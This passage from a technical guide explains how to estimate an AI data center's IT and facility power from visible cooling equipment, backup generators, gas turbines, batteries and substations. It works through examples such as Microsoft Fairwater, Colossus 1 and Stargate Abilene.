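2. At 111 kW per fan, each chiller has a cooling capacity of 2.0 MW, and all 24 have 48 MW.
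3. Subtracting the spares gives the capacity that the load can use.
4. Dividing by the cooling overhead gives IT power.
5. Multiplying by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives facility power.

| | No spares, low overhead | 4 spares, high overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers needed for the load | 24 | 20 |
| Usable cooling capacity | 48 MW | 40 MW |
| Cooling overhead | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| IT power | 45.7 MW | 33.3 MW |
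| Facility power | 64.0 MW | 46.7 MW |

The first estimate of IT power is 37% higher than the second. Changing one assumption at a time shows where the difference comes from:

| Change from the first column | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 spares instead of none | 38.1 MW (−17%) | 53.3 MW (−17%) |
| Overhead of 1.20 instead of 1.05 | 40.0 MW (−12.5%) | 56.0 MW (−12.5%) |
| Peak PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4 | 45.7 MW (no change) | 54.9 MW (−14%) |

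Spare chillers affect the estimate most, but only because there are four of them. If all 24 chillers formed a single group, its one spare would reduce estimated IT power by just 4%, and the overhead would matter more. An analyst with limited time should therefore work out how the chillers are grouped before refining the overhead. The chillers' rating deserves at least as much care, because if each were rated at 1.65 MW, as in the Colossus 2 estimate, IT power would fall by about 17% even without spares.

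Facility power can also be estimated without the overhead. At full load, the usable cooling capacity equals the power of everything whose heat enters the loop. The chillers' own electricity, a quarter of that amount at this efficiency, makes up nearly all the rest:

Facility power ≈ usable cooling capacity × (1 + 1/4)

This gives 60 MW with no spares and 50 MW with four, plus perhaps 1% for losses in outdoor transformers. The table's range is wider, at 46.7 to 64.0 MW, because it uses a peak PUE of 1.4 for both overheads. But with these chillers, an overhead of 1.05 implies a peak PUE of about 1.32, and an overhead of 1.20 implies about 1.51.

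## How liquid-cooled AI halls change what is visible

A data center with 48 MW of IT power may have about 27 chillers on its roof or no outdoor cooling units, depending on whether it uses chilled water or outside air for cooling. Most new AI halls use liquid cooling, which puts large equipment outdoors. The amount of heat each fan removes depends on the liquid's temperature, which satellite images don't show.

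### Buildings without outdoor cooling units

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe two 48 MW buildings. One belongs to QTS, a company that rents out data centers, and has air-cooled chillers on its roof. It needs about 27 chillers, assuming 2 MW per chiller and a cooling overhead of 1.1. The other is Microsoft's standard "Ballard" design, which has no chillers, dry coolers or cooling towers.

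In a Ballard building, fans pull outside air through filters and into the server rooms. If the air is too warm, the system adds water, which cools the air as it evaporates. The air passes through the servers, and exhaust fans blow it outside. The design works even near Phoenix, Arizona, where temperatures above 30 °C are common, because the air is dry. It uses more than 2 liters of water per kilowatt-hour there, compared with Microsoft's average of 0.3. Where the climate doesn't suit this method, Microsoft places dry coolers outside the building, as at one site in Iowa.

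Meta's older data centers, which look like an H from above, use a similar system on three levels. They are much bigger than competitors' buildings with the same or more power, because the extra space lets the fans run more slowly. Estimating their power from floor area would therefore give too high a figure.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes less about its buildings. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe it also cools them with outside air, which enters through louvers (slatted openings in the walls) and leaves through exhaust fans on the roof. The largest building they show on a campus in Manassas, Virginia, has 50 MW of IT power and no apparent outdoor cooling units.

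Epoch AI leaves the standard AWS building outside its cooling model because the cooling system is hard to analyze from above. A rough calculation shows why. As a rule of thumb, servers need 165 cubic feet of air per minute (about 0.078 m³ per second) for each kilowatt of heat, and the air warms by about 11 °C. A 48 MW building therefore needs about 3,700 m³ per second. If the air enters at 2.5 m/s, the openings have to cover about 1,500 m², such as a strip 5 m high along 300 m of wall. A vertical image doesn't show this strip. Even if it did, servers that warmed the air by 22 °C would need only half the airflow per kilowatt, so the same openings could serve twice the power.

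An analyst can instead use the known power of a similar building. Amazon's designs are similar enough that Epoch AI identified a site in Madison County, Mississippi, by comparing its buildings with an Amazon data center in Indiana. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* puts the first seven buildings of Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 525 MW, or 75 MW each. The full plan is for 30 buildings and 2.2 GW, or about 73 MW each. These figures may be facility power, and not every Amazon building has the same capacity. The building in Manassas, for example, is 50 MW.

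A 48 MW building of this kind could run about 34,000 Nvidia H100s, which are AI chips that air can cool. Each chip is rated at 700 W but needs roughly 1.4 kW of IT power including its share of the server and network.

Air-cooled buildings can also hold liquid-cooled racks, usually by means of a sidecar, a cabinet next to the rack with a radiator and fans. Liquid carries heat from the chips to the radiator, which releases it into the air of the hall. The building's normal air cooling then removes the heat. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) reports that the company uses "Heat Exchanger Units" to cool AI hardware in many of its existing data centers.

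Meta seems to have chosen sidecars for speed. According to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), Meta's H-shaped buildings took two to two and a half years to build. Its newer halls, which are effectively large tents with air cooling and sidecars, are meant to take six months. A lack of visible water-cooling equipment is therefore weak evidence that a building lacks the latest chips.

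### How direct-to-chip cooling moves heat outdoors

Air cooling becomes impractical for racks that produce a lot of heat. By the same rule of thumb, a 120 kW rack would need about 9.3 m³ of air per second. That air would have to enter the rack's front, which has an area of about 1.3 m², at 7 m/s and then pass through the narrow gaps inside the servers. Water that warms by 10 °C can carry away the same heat at 2.9 liters per second.

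Power per rack is also rising. *Inside the 800VDC Revolution* (Bontigui, Ontiveros and Wang, 2026) gives figures of up to 180–220 kW for racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and close to 660 kW for a later design.

Coolant distribution units, which contain pumps and a heat exchanger, pass heat from the liquid in the racks to the building's water loop. One unit typically handles more than 1 MW, enough for at least eight 120 kW racks.

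A building cooled by outside air releases its heat through openings along its walls and roof. In a liquid-cooled hall, pipes carry most of the heat to a few large groups of machines, which are much easier to see than those openings.

Some of the heat still goes into the air of the hall. In Trane's design for Albuquerque, that share is 12%. At Fairwater, its AI data center in Wisconsin, Microsoft uses closed-loop liquid cooling for over 90% of the capacity. The rest is traditional servers cooled by outside air, with water added on the hottest days.

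The share of heat removed by air may shrink further. SentiSense's *Nvidia Develops Breakthrough Cooling Tech for AI Machines*, a summary for investors, describes the Vera Rubin racks as fully liquid-cooled, with no fans. But an AI site also has storage, ordinary servers and electrical rooms, so it will still need some air cooling.

The equipment for this air load can be hard to see. In *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04*, SynMax, a company that monitors industrial sites, describes two neighboring halls at Fairwater. One is served by a large fan array, and the other has cooling units mounted on its sides. A drone's thermal camera detected warm sections in the fan array but no strong signal from the other hall, which Microsoft had reported as operational. SynMax attributes the difference to the cooling design.

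### Why hotter liquid changes the estimate

On a 35 °C day, a dry cooler removes about twice as much heat from liquid entering at 55 °C as from liquid entering at 45 °C. The next table shows how many units with 24 small fans a 100 MW heat load would need, without spares, based on the earlier rules for such units.

| Equipment, with outside air at 35 °C | Heat removed per unit | Units for 100 MW |
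|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | 2.7 MW | 38 |
| Dry cooler, liquid enters at 55 °C | 2.2 MW | 46 |
| Dry cooler, liquid enters at 45 °C | 1.1 MW | 92 |

A hall without chillers can therefore have more fans outside than one with chillers.

A dry cooler's capacity depends on the temperature of the liquid returning to it, but manufacturers usually publish the temperature of the liquid entering the rack. If liquid enters the chips at 45 °C and leaves at 55 °C, the building's water reaches the dry cooler at about 53 °C, because a heat exchanger typically needs a gap of 2 to 3 °C between its two sides. On a 35 °C day, the 24-fan unit removes about 2.0 MW under these conditions. Using the published 45 °C instead of 53 °C would give an estimate of 1.1 MW, which is 45% too low.

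Nvidia gives the 45 °C figure for Vera Rubin, according to ACHR News' *JCI targets data center boom with scalable cooling*. It doesn't apply to systems that use Google's or Amazon's own chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that large operators typically supply their servers with air above 30 °C, and sometimes above 40 °C, but air temperature is weak evidence of what a liquid loop can tolerate. For sites with Google's or Amazon's chips, the best evidence is a design document or permit that lists the water temperatures.

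### Whether new AI halls still need chillers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented Vera Rubin at a trade show in Las Vegas on January 5, 2026. Reuters' *Data center cooling-related stocks drop after Nvidia CEO Huang's comments* (2026) quotes him as saying "no water chillers are necessary" for data centers. Investors took this as bad news for chiller makers. Bloomberg's *Data-Center Cooling Stocks Sink After Nvidia CEO’s CES Talk* (2026) reports that Johnson Controls shares ended the next day down 6.2% and Trane shares down 2.5%.

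Whether Huang is right depends on how hot the outside air gets. To supply the chips at 45 °C, the building's water has to return from outdoors at about 43 °C. In the example above, the dry cooler has to cool it from 53 °C to 43 °C. If its effectiveness is 0.65, as assumed earlier, it can do this until the outside air reaches about 38 °C. Above that, the site needs a larger coil, a lower load, adiabatic pads or some chillers. Trane's design for Albuquerque, for example, assumes air at up to 40 °C. According to SentiSense's summary, Vera Rubin removes the need for chillers "in most climates", which fits this calculation better than Huang's unqualified statement.

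Engineers and cooling companies have raised similar objections. Ozgur Duzgunoglu, design and engineering director at the data center company Telehouse, told the trade publication Capacity that dense computing still needs a reliable way to release its heat in peak conditions. Johnson Controls, which sells cooling equipment, also says data centers will continue to need it. These objections concern the hottest days and the equipment that Nvidia doesn't make, so they don't contradict the claim that chips can run on 45 °C liquid.

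An operator may also want colder water than the chips require. Trane's design supplies its liquid-cooled loop at 26 °C, about 17 °C colder than the building water Vera Rubin would need. A dry cooler can't produce water that cold on a hot day, so a site built this way needs chillers even if its chips can run on warmer water. An operator who expects to install several generations of chips might accept the extra cost for the flexibility.

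Equipment makers are preparing for both possibilities. Trane Technologies offers two reference designs for Rubin sites that together cover free cooling, heat recovery and air-cooled equipment. Trane's *Data Center Line Card* (2026) includes a "trim cooler" that uses outside air when possible, and water-cooled chillers of up to 21 MW each. Bontigui and colleagues expect chillers, pumps and fans to remain in data centers as other electrical equipment changes.

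If operators do stop buying chillers, they will probably buy dry coolers instead, according to Beran, an industry source cited in Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia*. But dry coolers outside a building don't prove that it has no chillers inside. Contracting Business' *Johnson Controls Highlights Data Center Cooling Innovations at AHR 2026* describes a forthcoming 10 MW water-cooled chiller that releases its heat through dry coolers instead of cooling towers.

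An indoor chiller of this kind changes how much heat the fans can release. If the hall needs water at 26 °C and the outside air is at 35 °C, a dry cooler alone could not supply it. With a chiller, the liquid going to the dry cooler could be at 50 °C, and each 0.9 m fan would release about 68 kW of heat. If the chiller removes five units of heat per unit of electricity, five-sixths of that heat, or about 57 kW, comes from the building.

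Chillers show little sign of disappearing at the sites described so far. Stargate Abilene's newest buildings have slightly larger ones, and Google plans more cooling towers in Omaha. However, companies planned these sites before Vera Rubin was available, so they are weak evidence of what operators will install for it. It is reasonable to assume that a building that opened by 2026 has chillers unless the operator or a permit indicates otherwise.

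### The Microsoft Fairwater misidentification

Microsoft announced its Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in September 2025. Hot water flows from the AI hall to cooling "fins" on each side, where 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 m) wide, cool it before it returns to the building. The water stays in a closed loop, so none of it evaporates, and Microsoft fills the loop once, during construction.

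From above, the fans are easy to mistake for cooling towers. They are wider than the 5.5 m tower fans at Google's Omaha site. The alt text for an illustration in Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* mentions "cylindrical cooling towers". Microsoft also says its site has the second-largest water-cooled chiller plant in the world, and water-cooled chillers usually work with evaporative towers.

Epoch AI made this mistake in its 1.5 GW estimate and later learned that the equipment used dry cooling. Other descriptions also point to dry cooling. heise online's *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center"* describes finned pipes under the fans that carry water and release its heat into the surrounding air. Glenn Lockwood, who publishes notes on large computing systems, identifies the equipment as closed-loop dry coolers.

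Estimates based on fan size can have large errors. The 172 fans, each 6.1 m in diameter, have a total area of about 5,020 m². Under the Omaha rule, a cooling tower cell with a fan this size would remove 6.1² / 4 = 9.3 MW of heat, and 172 cells would remove 1.6 GW. This is close to Epoch AI's 1.5 GW, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Epoch AI's model gave 15 MW per fan for Omaha. Scaled up for the larger fans here, that would total about 3.2 GW, so Epoch AI probably used a different fan count or version of the model for its 1.5 GW figure.

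For dry equipment, the earlier rule of 7 kW per square meter per degree gives about 0.2 MW per fan for each degree the liquid is hotter than the air. The array would then release about 350 MW at a difference of 10 °C and 700 MW at 20 °C.

| Equipment | Conditions | Heat released per m² of fan |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | Omaha flow, water cooled by 10 °F | 320 kW |
| Air-cooled chiller | Air at 35 °C, compressor heat included | 220 kW |
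| Dry cooler | Liquid 20 °C hotter than air | 140 kW |
| Dry cooler | Liquid 10 °C hotter than air | 70 kW |

Fans in wet cooling towers remove more heat than fans in dry coolers because of evaporation. Each kilogram of air gains about 35 kJ in Marley's cooling tower example, but only about 6.5 kJ in a dry cooler whose liquid is 10 °C hotter than the air.

The current estimate for Fairwater is much lower than 1.5 GW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, updated in July 2026, lists 369 MW of IT power for Building 1, or 737 MW when Building 2 opens, which it expects in February 2027. The page doesn't list the cooling model among its sources, so the fans can serve as a partial check:

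1. At a cooling overhead of 1.1, 369 MW of IT power produces 406 MW of heat.
2. If 90% of the heat goes into the closed loop, the loop carries 365 MW.
3. If chillers remove seven units of heat per unit of electricity, their compressors raise the total to 417 MW.
4. Each of the 172 fans has to release 2.4 MW, which requires liquid about 12 °C hotter than the air.

Chillers can easily supply liquid that hot, so the fans are consistent with 369 MW. But the same assumptions give about 310 MW of IT power at a temperature difference of 10 °C and 620 MW at 20 °C, so the fans don't confirm that figure. Lockwood thinks Fairwater is the 450 MW data center that Microsoft was already known to be building in Mount Pleasant. If 450 MW is the site's facility power, 369 MW of IT power implies a peak PUE of about 1.2, which is Epoch AI's default for large operators.

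SynMax lists only 72 MW for the hall that the fan array serves. If this were the hall's full IT power and all 172 fans served it, the liquid would need to be less than 3 °C hotter than the air. An operator probably wouldn't buy so many large fans for such a small load, so the 72 MW may cover only an early phase or part of the hall.

Comparing power with floor area would also have revealed a problem with the 1.5 GW figure. Microsoft gives a combined area of 1.2 million square feet (111,500 m²) for three buildings, which Lockwood identifies as the AI hall, the storage hall and the cooling plant. At 1.5 GW, Fairwater would use about 13 kW per square meter, compared with 4.0 kW at 450 MW and 3.4 kW in the plan for New Carlisle, another large AI site. A dense two-story AI hall could exceed the usual range, but a figure four times New Carlisle's is reason to check the equipment type again.

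A document from the regional grid operator, MISO, could have made the wrong estimate seem right. Epoch AI notes that MISO was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026, which nearly matches the cooling tower model's estimate of 1.5 GW. But the model's estimate was for one building, and MISO's figure covered all of Microsoft's planned load in the area.

In November 2025, Epoch AI projected in *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* that four buildings would use 3.3 GW, or about 825 MW each, and warned that this estimate was more speculative than others. Its current figure for Building 1 is 369 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, that corresponds to 443 to 517 MW of facility power, a little over half the earlier per-building average.

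The projection for the whole campus changed less than the estimate for each building, because Epoch AI now expects eleven buildings instead of four. It projects 2,263 MW of IT power by 2028, or roughly 2.7 to 3.2 GW of facility power.

For a similar Microsoft site near Atlanta, Georgia, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* does use the cooling model, along with drone images and other evidence. It gives 636 MW of IT power for four buildings, or 159 MW each, which is close to the average of about 170 MW for the nine later buildings planned in Wisconsin. These figures may not be independent, but they suggest that the cooling model gives plausible results for this design once the analyst has identified the equipment correctly.

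### Estimating a site with chillers and dry coolers

Many liquid-cooled sites have both types of equipment, such as chillers for the air in the halls and dry coolers for the liquid that cools the chips. Suppose a building has eight air-cooled chillers and 48 dry coolers, each with 24 small fans, and the outside air reaches 35 °C on the hottest day. The estimates below use a cooling overhead of 1.1 and don't subtract spares.

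| Assumption | Chillers | Dry coolers | Total cooling capacity | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid reaches the dry coolers at 45 °C | 22 MW | 52 MW | 74 MW | 67 MW |
| Liquid reaches the dry coolers at 53 °C | 22 MW | 94 MW | 116 MW | 105 MW |
| All 56 units mistaken for chillers | – | – | 151 MW | 137 MW |

The liquid temperature affects the IT power estimate here far more than spare chillers do. If two of the eight chillers were spares, the estimate would fall by only about 5 MW.

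The chillers' share of total cooling capacity gives a hint about the liquid's temperature. In a mostly liquid-cooled hall, air carries perhaps 10 to 15% of the heat. The chillers make up 29% of the total capacity if the liquid arrives at 45 °C, but 19% if it arrives at 53 °C. One or two spare chillers could more easily explain the gap between 19% and the share of heat carried by air, so 53 °C is more likely. This inference fails if the hall has many air-cooled servers or if the chillers also help cool the liquid loop.

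These rules help to avoid the largest errors:

1. Don't identify a cooling tower by its fan size alone. Water vapor above the fans in cold weather suggests a tower. So does an air permit that limits drift, since only wet equipment produces it. If the operator says that its cooling loop is closed and loses no water to evaporation, the fans are probably dry.
2. Follow the pipes to find out which equipment serves the air in the halls and which serves the liquid loop. Construction photographs can help before the builder covers the pipes.
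3. Estimate each type separately, using the same hot-day air temperature for both. If they serve separate loops, add the results.
4. If dry coolers release the heat from indoor chillers, count only the dry coolers and subtract the compressor heat. Adding the chillers would count the building's heat twice.
5. If outdoor chillers finish cooling water that has already passed through dry coolers, add the two capacities. Use the dry coolers' capacity on the hottest day, which may be close to zero if the water comes back at 35 to 40 °C.
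6. If the liquid temperature is unknown, calculate the dry coolers' capacity for liquid 10 °C and 20 °C hotter than the air, and report both results. A permit, design document or statement about the cooling loop may narrow the range.
7. Check the sides of the buildings in an angled image. Side-mounted units and louvers may serve storage halls or air-cooled servers that the count from above leaves out.

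## Backup generators and on-site turbines

Sixty diesel generators of 3 MW each can supply 180 MW. If one in five is a spare, they back up 144 MW of facility power, or 120 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2. At most data centers this is a useful check on the estimate from cooling equipment, because operators often buy enough generators to run the whole site. Some of the largest AI sites have far fewer, so their generators give only a rough minimum for the site's power capacity.

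### What the generators are for

When the grid fails, batteries power the servers until the generators start. The batteries usually last 5 to 10 minutes, according to *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024). A generator takes about 60 seconds to reach full power, so there is time for a second attempt if an engine doesn't start. Operators commonly store enough fuel for 24 to 48 hours at full load.

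Most large data centers use many medium-sized generators instead of a few very large ones. Ontiveros and colleagues say that generators on big campuses are normally 2 to 3 MW, because other industries use the same models and they are easy to buy. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* gives a range of 2 to 4 MW and cites an Amazon data center in Manassas, Virginia, with 93 generators of 2.5 MW each, or 232.5 MW in total. According to Breathe Project's *Diesel Generators at Data Centers*, Virginia had issued permits for more than 10,500 data center generators by the end of 2025, with a total capacity of 27 GW, or an average of about 2.6 MW each.

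### Standby and continuous ratings

A diesel generator has several ratings, because an engine that runs for a few hours a year can work harder than one that runs for weeks. Cummins' *Data Center Continuous Ratings*, a paper from the American engine maker, and Cummins' *Specifying Standby Generator Set Requirements for Data Centers* (2023) summarize the main ones:

| Rating | Running time per year | Load |
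|---|---|---|
| Standby | Up to 200 hours | Variable |
| Prime | Unlimited | Variable, averaging no more than 70% of the rating |
| Continuous | Unlimited | Constant, up to 100% of the rating |
| Data center | Unlimited | Variable or constant |

For two Cummins generators, the rating for long running is only 8 to 10% below the standby rating. A data sheet from Cummins (2024) lists the C3000D6EB at 3,000 kW standby and 2,750 kW for both the prime and data center ratings. Cummins' *WPC 2500 kW 2500DQKAN Submittal* (2025) lists a smaller machine at 2,500 kW standby and 2,250 kW prime.

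Sixty of the larger machines total 180 MW at the standby rating and 165 MW at the data center rating. With only the prime rating, they could still reach 165 MW for a while, but they would have to average less than about 116 MW over a long outage. The rating matters at sites that follow the Uptime Institute's Tier 3 or Tier 4 standards. Of the standby, prime and continuous ratings, only the continuous one meets those standards at its full value. Cummins also offers the data center rating at the full standby output after assessing a site, so 180 MW may still be right.

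Equipment lists that give capacity in kilovolt-amperes (kVA), which is voltage times current, can cause a larger error. The C3000D6EB is rated at 3,000 kW and 3,750 kVA. An analyst who reads the kVA figure as kilowatts overestimates the capacity by 25%.

### What an image shows

Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Data Drain* describes the backup generators in Northern Virginia as each the size of a rail car. Several details help to confirm the identification, but none of them gives the rating by itself:

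- **Length:** The box holds the engine, the alternator and usually a silencer, so a longer box often means a larger machine. But manufacturers can put different engines in the same box. Models of 2,750 and 3,000 kW appear on the same Cummins data sheet, and an analyst probably couldn't tell them apart from above.
- **Exhaust stack:** One or two short pipes rise from the roof or from one end. Their shadows may be easier to see than the pipes.
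- **Radiator end:** A fan cools the engine by blowing air through a radiator, usually at one end of the box. If the air leaves upward, that end may look like a dark grille and resemble a small cooling unit. The output on the Cummins data sheet already allows for this fan's power.
- **Fuel tank:** The tank is often under the generator, where an image can't show it. At a typical efficiency of 40%, a 3 MW diesel burns about 750 liters an hour, so 24 to 48 hours of fuel takes up 18 to 36 m³. Under a box 12 m long and 3 m wide, the tank would be 0.5 to 1 m deep. Separate tanks suggest that the operator wants longer running time, not more megawatts.
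- **Spacing:** Generators need gaps for air and maintenance. An empty, evenly spaced pad in a row probably marks a place for a later unit.

An analyst who can't identify the generator model has to use a range of capacities. Sixty generators of 2 to 3 MW each would total 120 to 180 MW, or about 154 MW at the Virginia average.

An air permit can remove most of this uncertainty. If it lists 60 generators of 3 MW each and the image shows 45 matching boxes, the installed capacity is 135 MW, and the other 15 generators are still only planned. Some permits list the fuel burned per hour instead, which the analyst has to convert into electrical output. A photograph of a generator's label can also help, because the model name may include the capacity. In the three Cummins model names on these data sheets, the number is the standby rating in kilowatts.

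If a site has generators of two sizes, the analyst needs to count each size separately, because the smaller ones may serve only the cooling equipment or an office.

### From the count to IT power

The conversion has two steps:

Facility power backed up = (number of generators − spares) × rating

IT power = facility power backed up / peak PUE

Generators also have to run the cooling, which is why the second step uses peak PUE and not the smaller cooling overhead.

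Ontiveros and colleagues describe a Microsoft site that can be used to check the formula. They believe each building has 48 MW of IT power in five halls of 9.6 MW. Beside each hall are four generators, apparently of 3 MW each, so each building has 20 generators totaling 60 MW. With no spares and a peak PUE of 1.2, the formula gives 50 MW of IT power, 4% above their figure. If one generator in five were a spare, it would give 40 MW, 17% below their figure.

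The first assumption fits better because if one of a hall's four generators failed, the other three could supply only 9 MW, less than the 9.6 MW that the computers alone can draw, so any spare would have to be outside this group of four. The check isn't fully independent, since Ontiveros and colleagues may have used the generators to estimate the building's capacity.

### How spare generators change the result

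Ontiveros and colleagues report that large data centers typically have N+1 generators but 2N battery systems and distribution units. Assuming the generators are also 2N would cut the estimate roughly in half. As with chillers, the effect of N+1 depends on how many generators share a spare. Some operators have no designated spare and let four generators share a load that three could carry, so each runs at no more than 75% of its capacity.

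The following table applies these schemes to 60 generators of 3 MW, at a peak PUE of 1.2:

| Scheme | Generators needed for the load | Facility power | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (no spares) | 60 | 180 MW | 150 MW |
| N+1, all in one group | 59 | 177 MW | 148 MW |
| N+1, groups of ten | 54 | 162 MW | 135 MW |
| N+1, groups of five | 48 | 144 MW | 120 MW |
| Four share the load of three | 45 | 135 MW | 113 MW |
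| 2N | 30 | 90 MW | 75 MW |

The transformers near the building can help narrow this range. In the design Ontiveros and colleagues describe, each low-voltage transformer has its own generator with a matching rating. Five generators beside four transformers would suggest that one generator is a spare. Equal numbers would not rule out a spare, because a spare generator may have its own transformer.

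Subtracting spares from the generator total gives an estimate of the site's capacity, not the power it draws. The Breathe Project estimates that American data centers had 55 GW of diesel generators in 2024 and used about 200 terawatt-hours of electricity that year. That is an average draw of about 23 GW, so the generators could supply 2.4 times the average draw. Spares account for some of the difference, and half-empty or lightly used buildings probably for much of the rest.

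### Why the largest AI sites have fewer generators

Epoch AI has found low backup capacity at some of these sites. One reason is that interrupting a training run does less harm than interrupting a bank's or hospital's computer services, which people need at once. A training run can usually restart from its last saved state, so an outage loses some hours of work. Generators for the whole site may cost more than that work is worth.

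Microsoft chose the location of its Fairwater site near Atlanta for its reliable grid supply, and therefore left out on-site generation and battery backup for the AI chips (*Infinite scale*, 2025). This saves money and construction time. Microsoft expects 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes without power a year.

Epoch AI estimates the site's IT power at 636 MW. Based on the ratios it takes from Nvidia's designs, AI servers would account for about 560 MW of that and everything else for about 76 MW. If generators covered only the 76 MW and its share of the cooling, they would need to supply about 92 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 31 units of 3 MW. An analyst who assumed that the generators backed up the whole site would conclude that it had 76 MW of IT power, about an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate.

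Meta made a similar choice for the tent-like halls it began building in 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* found no diesel generators at them and attributed this to the company's hurry. It also suggested that Meta might have to stop some work on the hottest summer days, when cooling takes more of the available power.

At Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, an on-site gas plant called Socrates South supplies a group of six tents. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* lists the plant's capacity as 200 MW and reports batteries nearby. Epoch AI's successive totals for the campus imply about 26 MW of IT power per tent, or 154 MW for all six. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the tents need 185 MW, which is only slightly less than the plant's capacity.

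A second plant, Socrates North, serves another six tents. A drone video from August 2026 showed three small diesel generators running there. Even at 3 MW each, they would supply only 9 MW, and they may have been helping to start the plant or powering construction work.

### Telling turbines from backup generators

Gas turbines have much more capacity than diesel generators, so confusing the two leads to large errors. Twelve 16.5 MW turbines total 198 MW, compared with 36 MW for twelve 3 MW diesel generators.

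Turbines are easiest to count by their round exhaust stacks. Epoch AI used the stacks to count seven turbines at Socrates South in January 2026 and ten in March. Square air filters are another clue, because a turbine needs a very large flow of clean air to burn its fuel. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists also noticed mushroom-shaped caps beyond the filters, and the caps cast curved shadows.

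Some gas equipment is harder to classify. Piston engines that burn gas can come in containers much like those of diesel generators, even when they are a site's main power supply. A gas pipeline may indicate main supply, and fuel tanks large enough for only a short outage may indicate backup. The opening date may also help, because a data center that opens before its substation is ready must generate its power on-site.

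As with diesels, a turbine count is of little use for estimating capacity without the model. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, lists turbines of 16.5, 35 and 50 MW among the permitted equipment for xAI's second site, so twelve turbines could total from 198 to 600 MW. Turbines also produce less power in hot weather because warm air is thinner. Manufacturers normally rate them at 15 °C, and output at 35 °C may be 10 to 20% lower.

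### The turbines at Colossus 1

Cleanview counted 12 turbines at Colossus 1 in a satellite image from May 2026 and identified them as Solar SMT-130 units of about 16.5 MW:

12 × 16.5 = 198 MW

Treating the turbines' capacity as the site's facility power would give an estimate of 141 to 165 MW of IT power, at a peak PUE of 1.4 to 1.2. Epoch AI puts the site's IT power at 340 MW, and Anthropic, which rents all the computing there, gives more than 300 MW. With 340 MW of IT power, the facility needs 408 to 476 MW, so the turbines could supply less than half.

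The site's history shows even more clearly that the number of turbines indicates on-site supply rather than demand. In April 2025 the site had 35 turbines, and Epoch AI's latest estimate of IT power was 278 MW. By May 2026 the number of turbines had fallen by two-thirds, while IT power had risen by 22%. The owner had removed turbines as grid power arrived. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin as data centers rush to turn on* reports that some stayed as backup, so turbines that had been the main supply changed roles without looking any different.

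The count is still useful when combined with grid power. Adding 300 MW from the grid gives the site about 498 MW of supply, which could support 356 to 415 MW of IT power. This range is an upper limit because an operator may keep some supply in reserve. Epoch AI's figure of 340 MW is just below the range.

Estimating Stargate Abilene's capacity from its gas turbines would have given a figure that was too high at first and too low later. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes ten turbines, five in place by September 2025 and the rest under construction. Cleanview found an initial capacity of 360 MW in permit documents, or 36 MW per turbine if these are the same ten machines. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 360 MW corresponds to 257 MW of IT power. In March 2026, when the plant looked complete, the site had 206 MW in operation. By November it had 824 MW, more than three times the estimate.

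### Counting batteries

Battery containers are easy to count, but their power capacity is hard to estimate from the count. Cleanview counted 119 Tesla Megapacks at Colossus 1 in satellite images and gives their capacity as about 120 MW, or about 1 MW per unit. Its timeline lists 168 units with 324 MW in May 2025, or about 1.9 MW per unit.

The likely reason is that Tesla has sold versions of the Megapack that store similar amounts of energy but discharge it over about four hours or about two. With the two-hour version, the 119 units could supply 230 MW. Neither version could power the whole site, and a satellite image doesn't show which one the owner bought.

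Batteries may also be there to smooth the power draw of large training runs, which can rise and fall sharply as thousands of chips start and stop together. Microsoft uses on-site storage this way near Atlanta, at a site where the AI chips have no conventional battery backup. Hugh Scott, an industry source quoted in Energy-Storage.news' *Batteries only technology that can keep pace with AI data centre power*, says that batteries also keep a data center's own generators from operating outside their limits. When batteries serve this purpose, their number depends on the size of the power swings, so adding their capacity to that of the generators would overstate how much of the site has backup.

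## Substations and transformers

A substation with four main transformers of 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) each can supply about 380 MW of facility power, or 285 MW if one of the four is a spare. For most sites, this estimate is an upper bound, because owners build substations for later phases and utilities may also use them for other customers. At sites that generate their own power, the estimate can be far below the facility's actual power.

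### What a substation does

Raising a power line's voltage reduces losses because the line carries the same power with less current, and losses grow with the square of the current. Ontiveros and colleagues report that large American campuses typically sit near lines of 138, 230 or 345 kilovolts (kV). The main transformers in a substation lower this to between 11 and 33 kV, which is safer near buildings. Smaller transformers beside the data halls then lower it to about 415 volts.

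A transformer has two copper coils and a steel core. Alternating current in the first coil produces a changing magnetic field, which drives a current in the second. If the second coil has fewer turns, its voltage is lower and its current is higher, while the power stays nearly the same.

### From MVA to megawatts

A transformer's MVA rating, like a generator's kVA rating, is higher than the useful power it can supply. The ratio of useful power in megawatts to MVA is the power factor. Ontiveros and colleagues give a typical difference of 5%, though operators often plan for 10% to be safe. The conversion is:

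Capacity in MW = (number of main transformers − spares) × rating in MVA × power factor

For four transformers of 100 MVA:

| | Power factor 0.95 | Power factor 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| All four may carry load | 380 MW | 360 MW |
| One is a spare | 285 MW | 270 MW |

The result is facility power, because the cooling equipment draws on the same transformers. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, 380 MW of facility power corresponds to 271–317 MW of IT power, and 285 MW corresponds to 204–238 MW.

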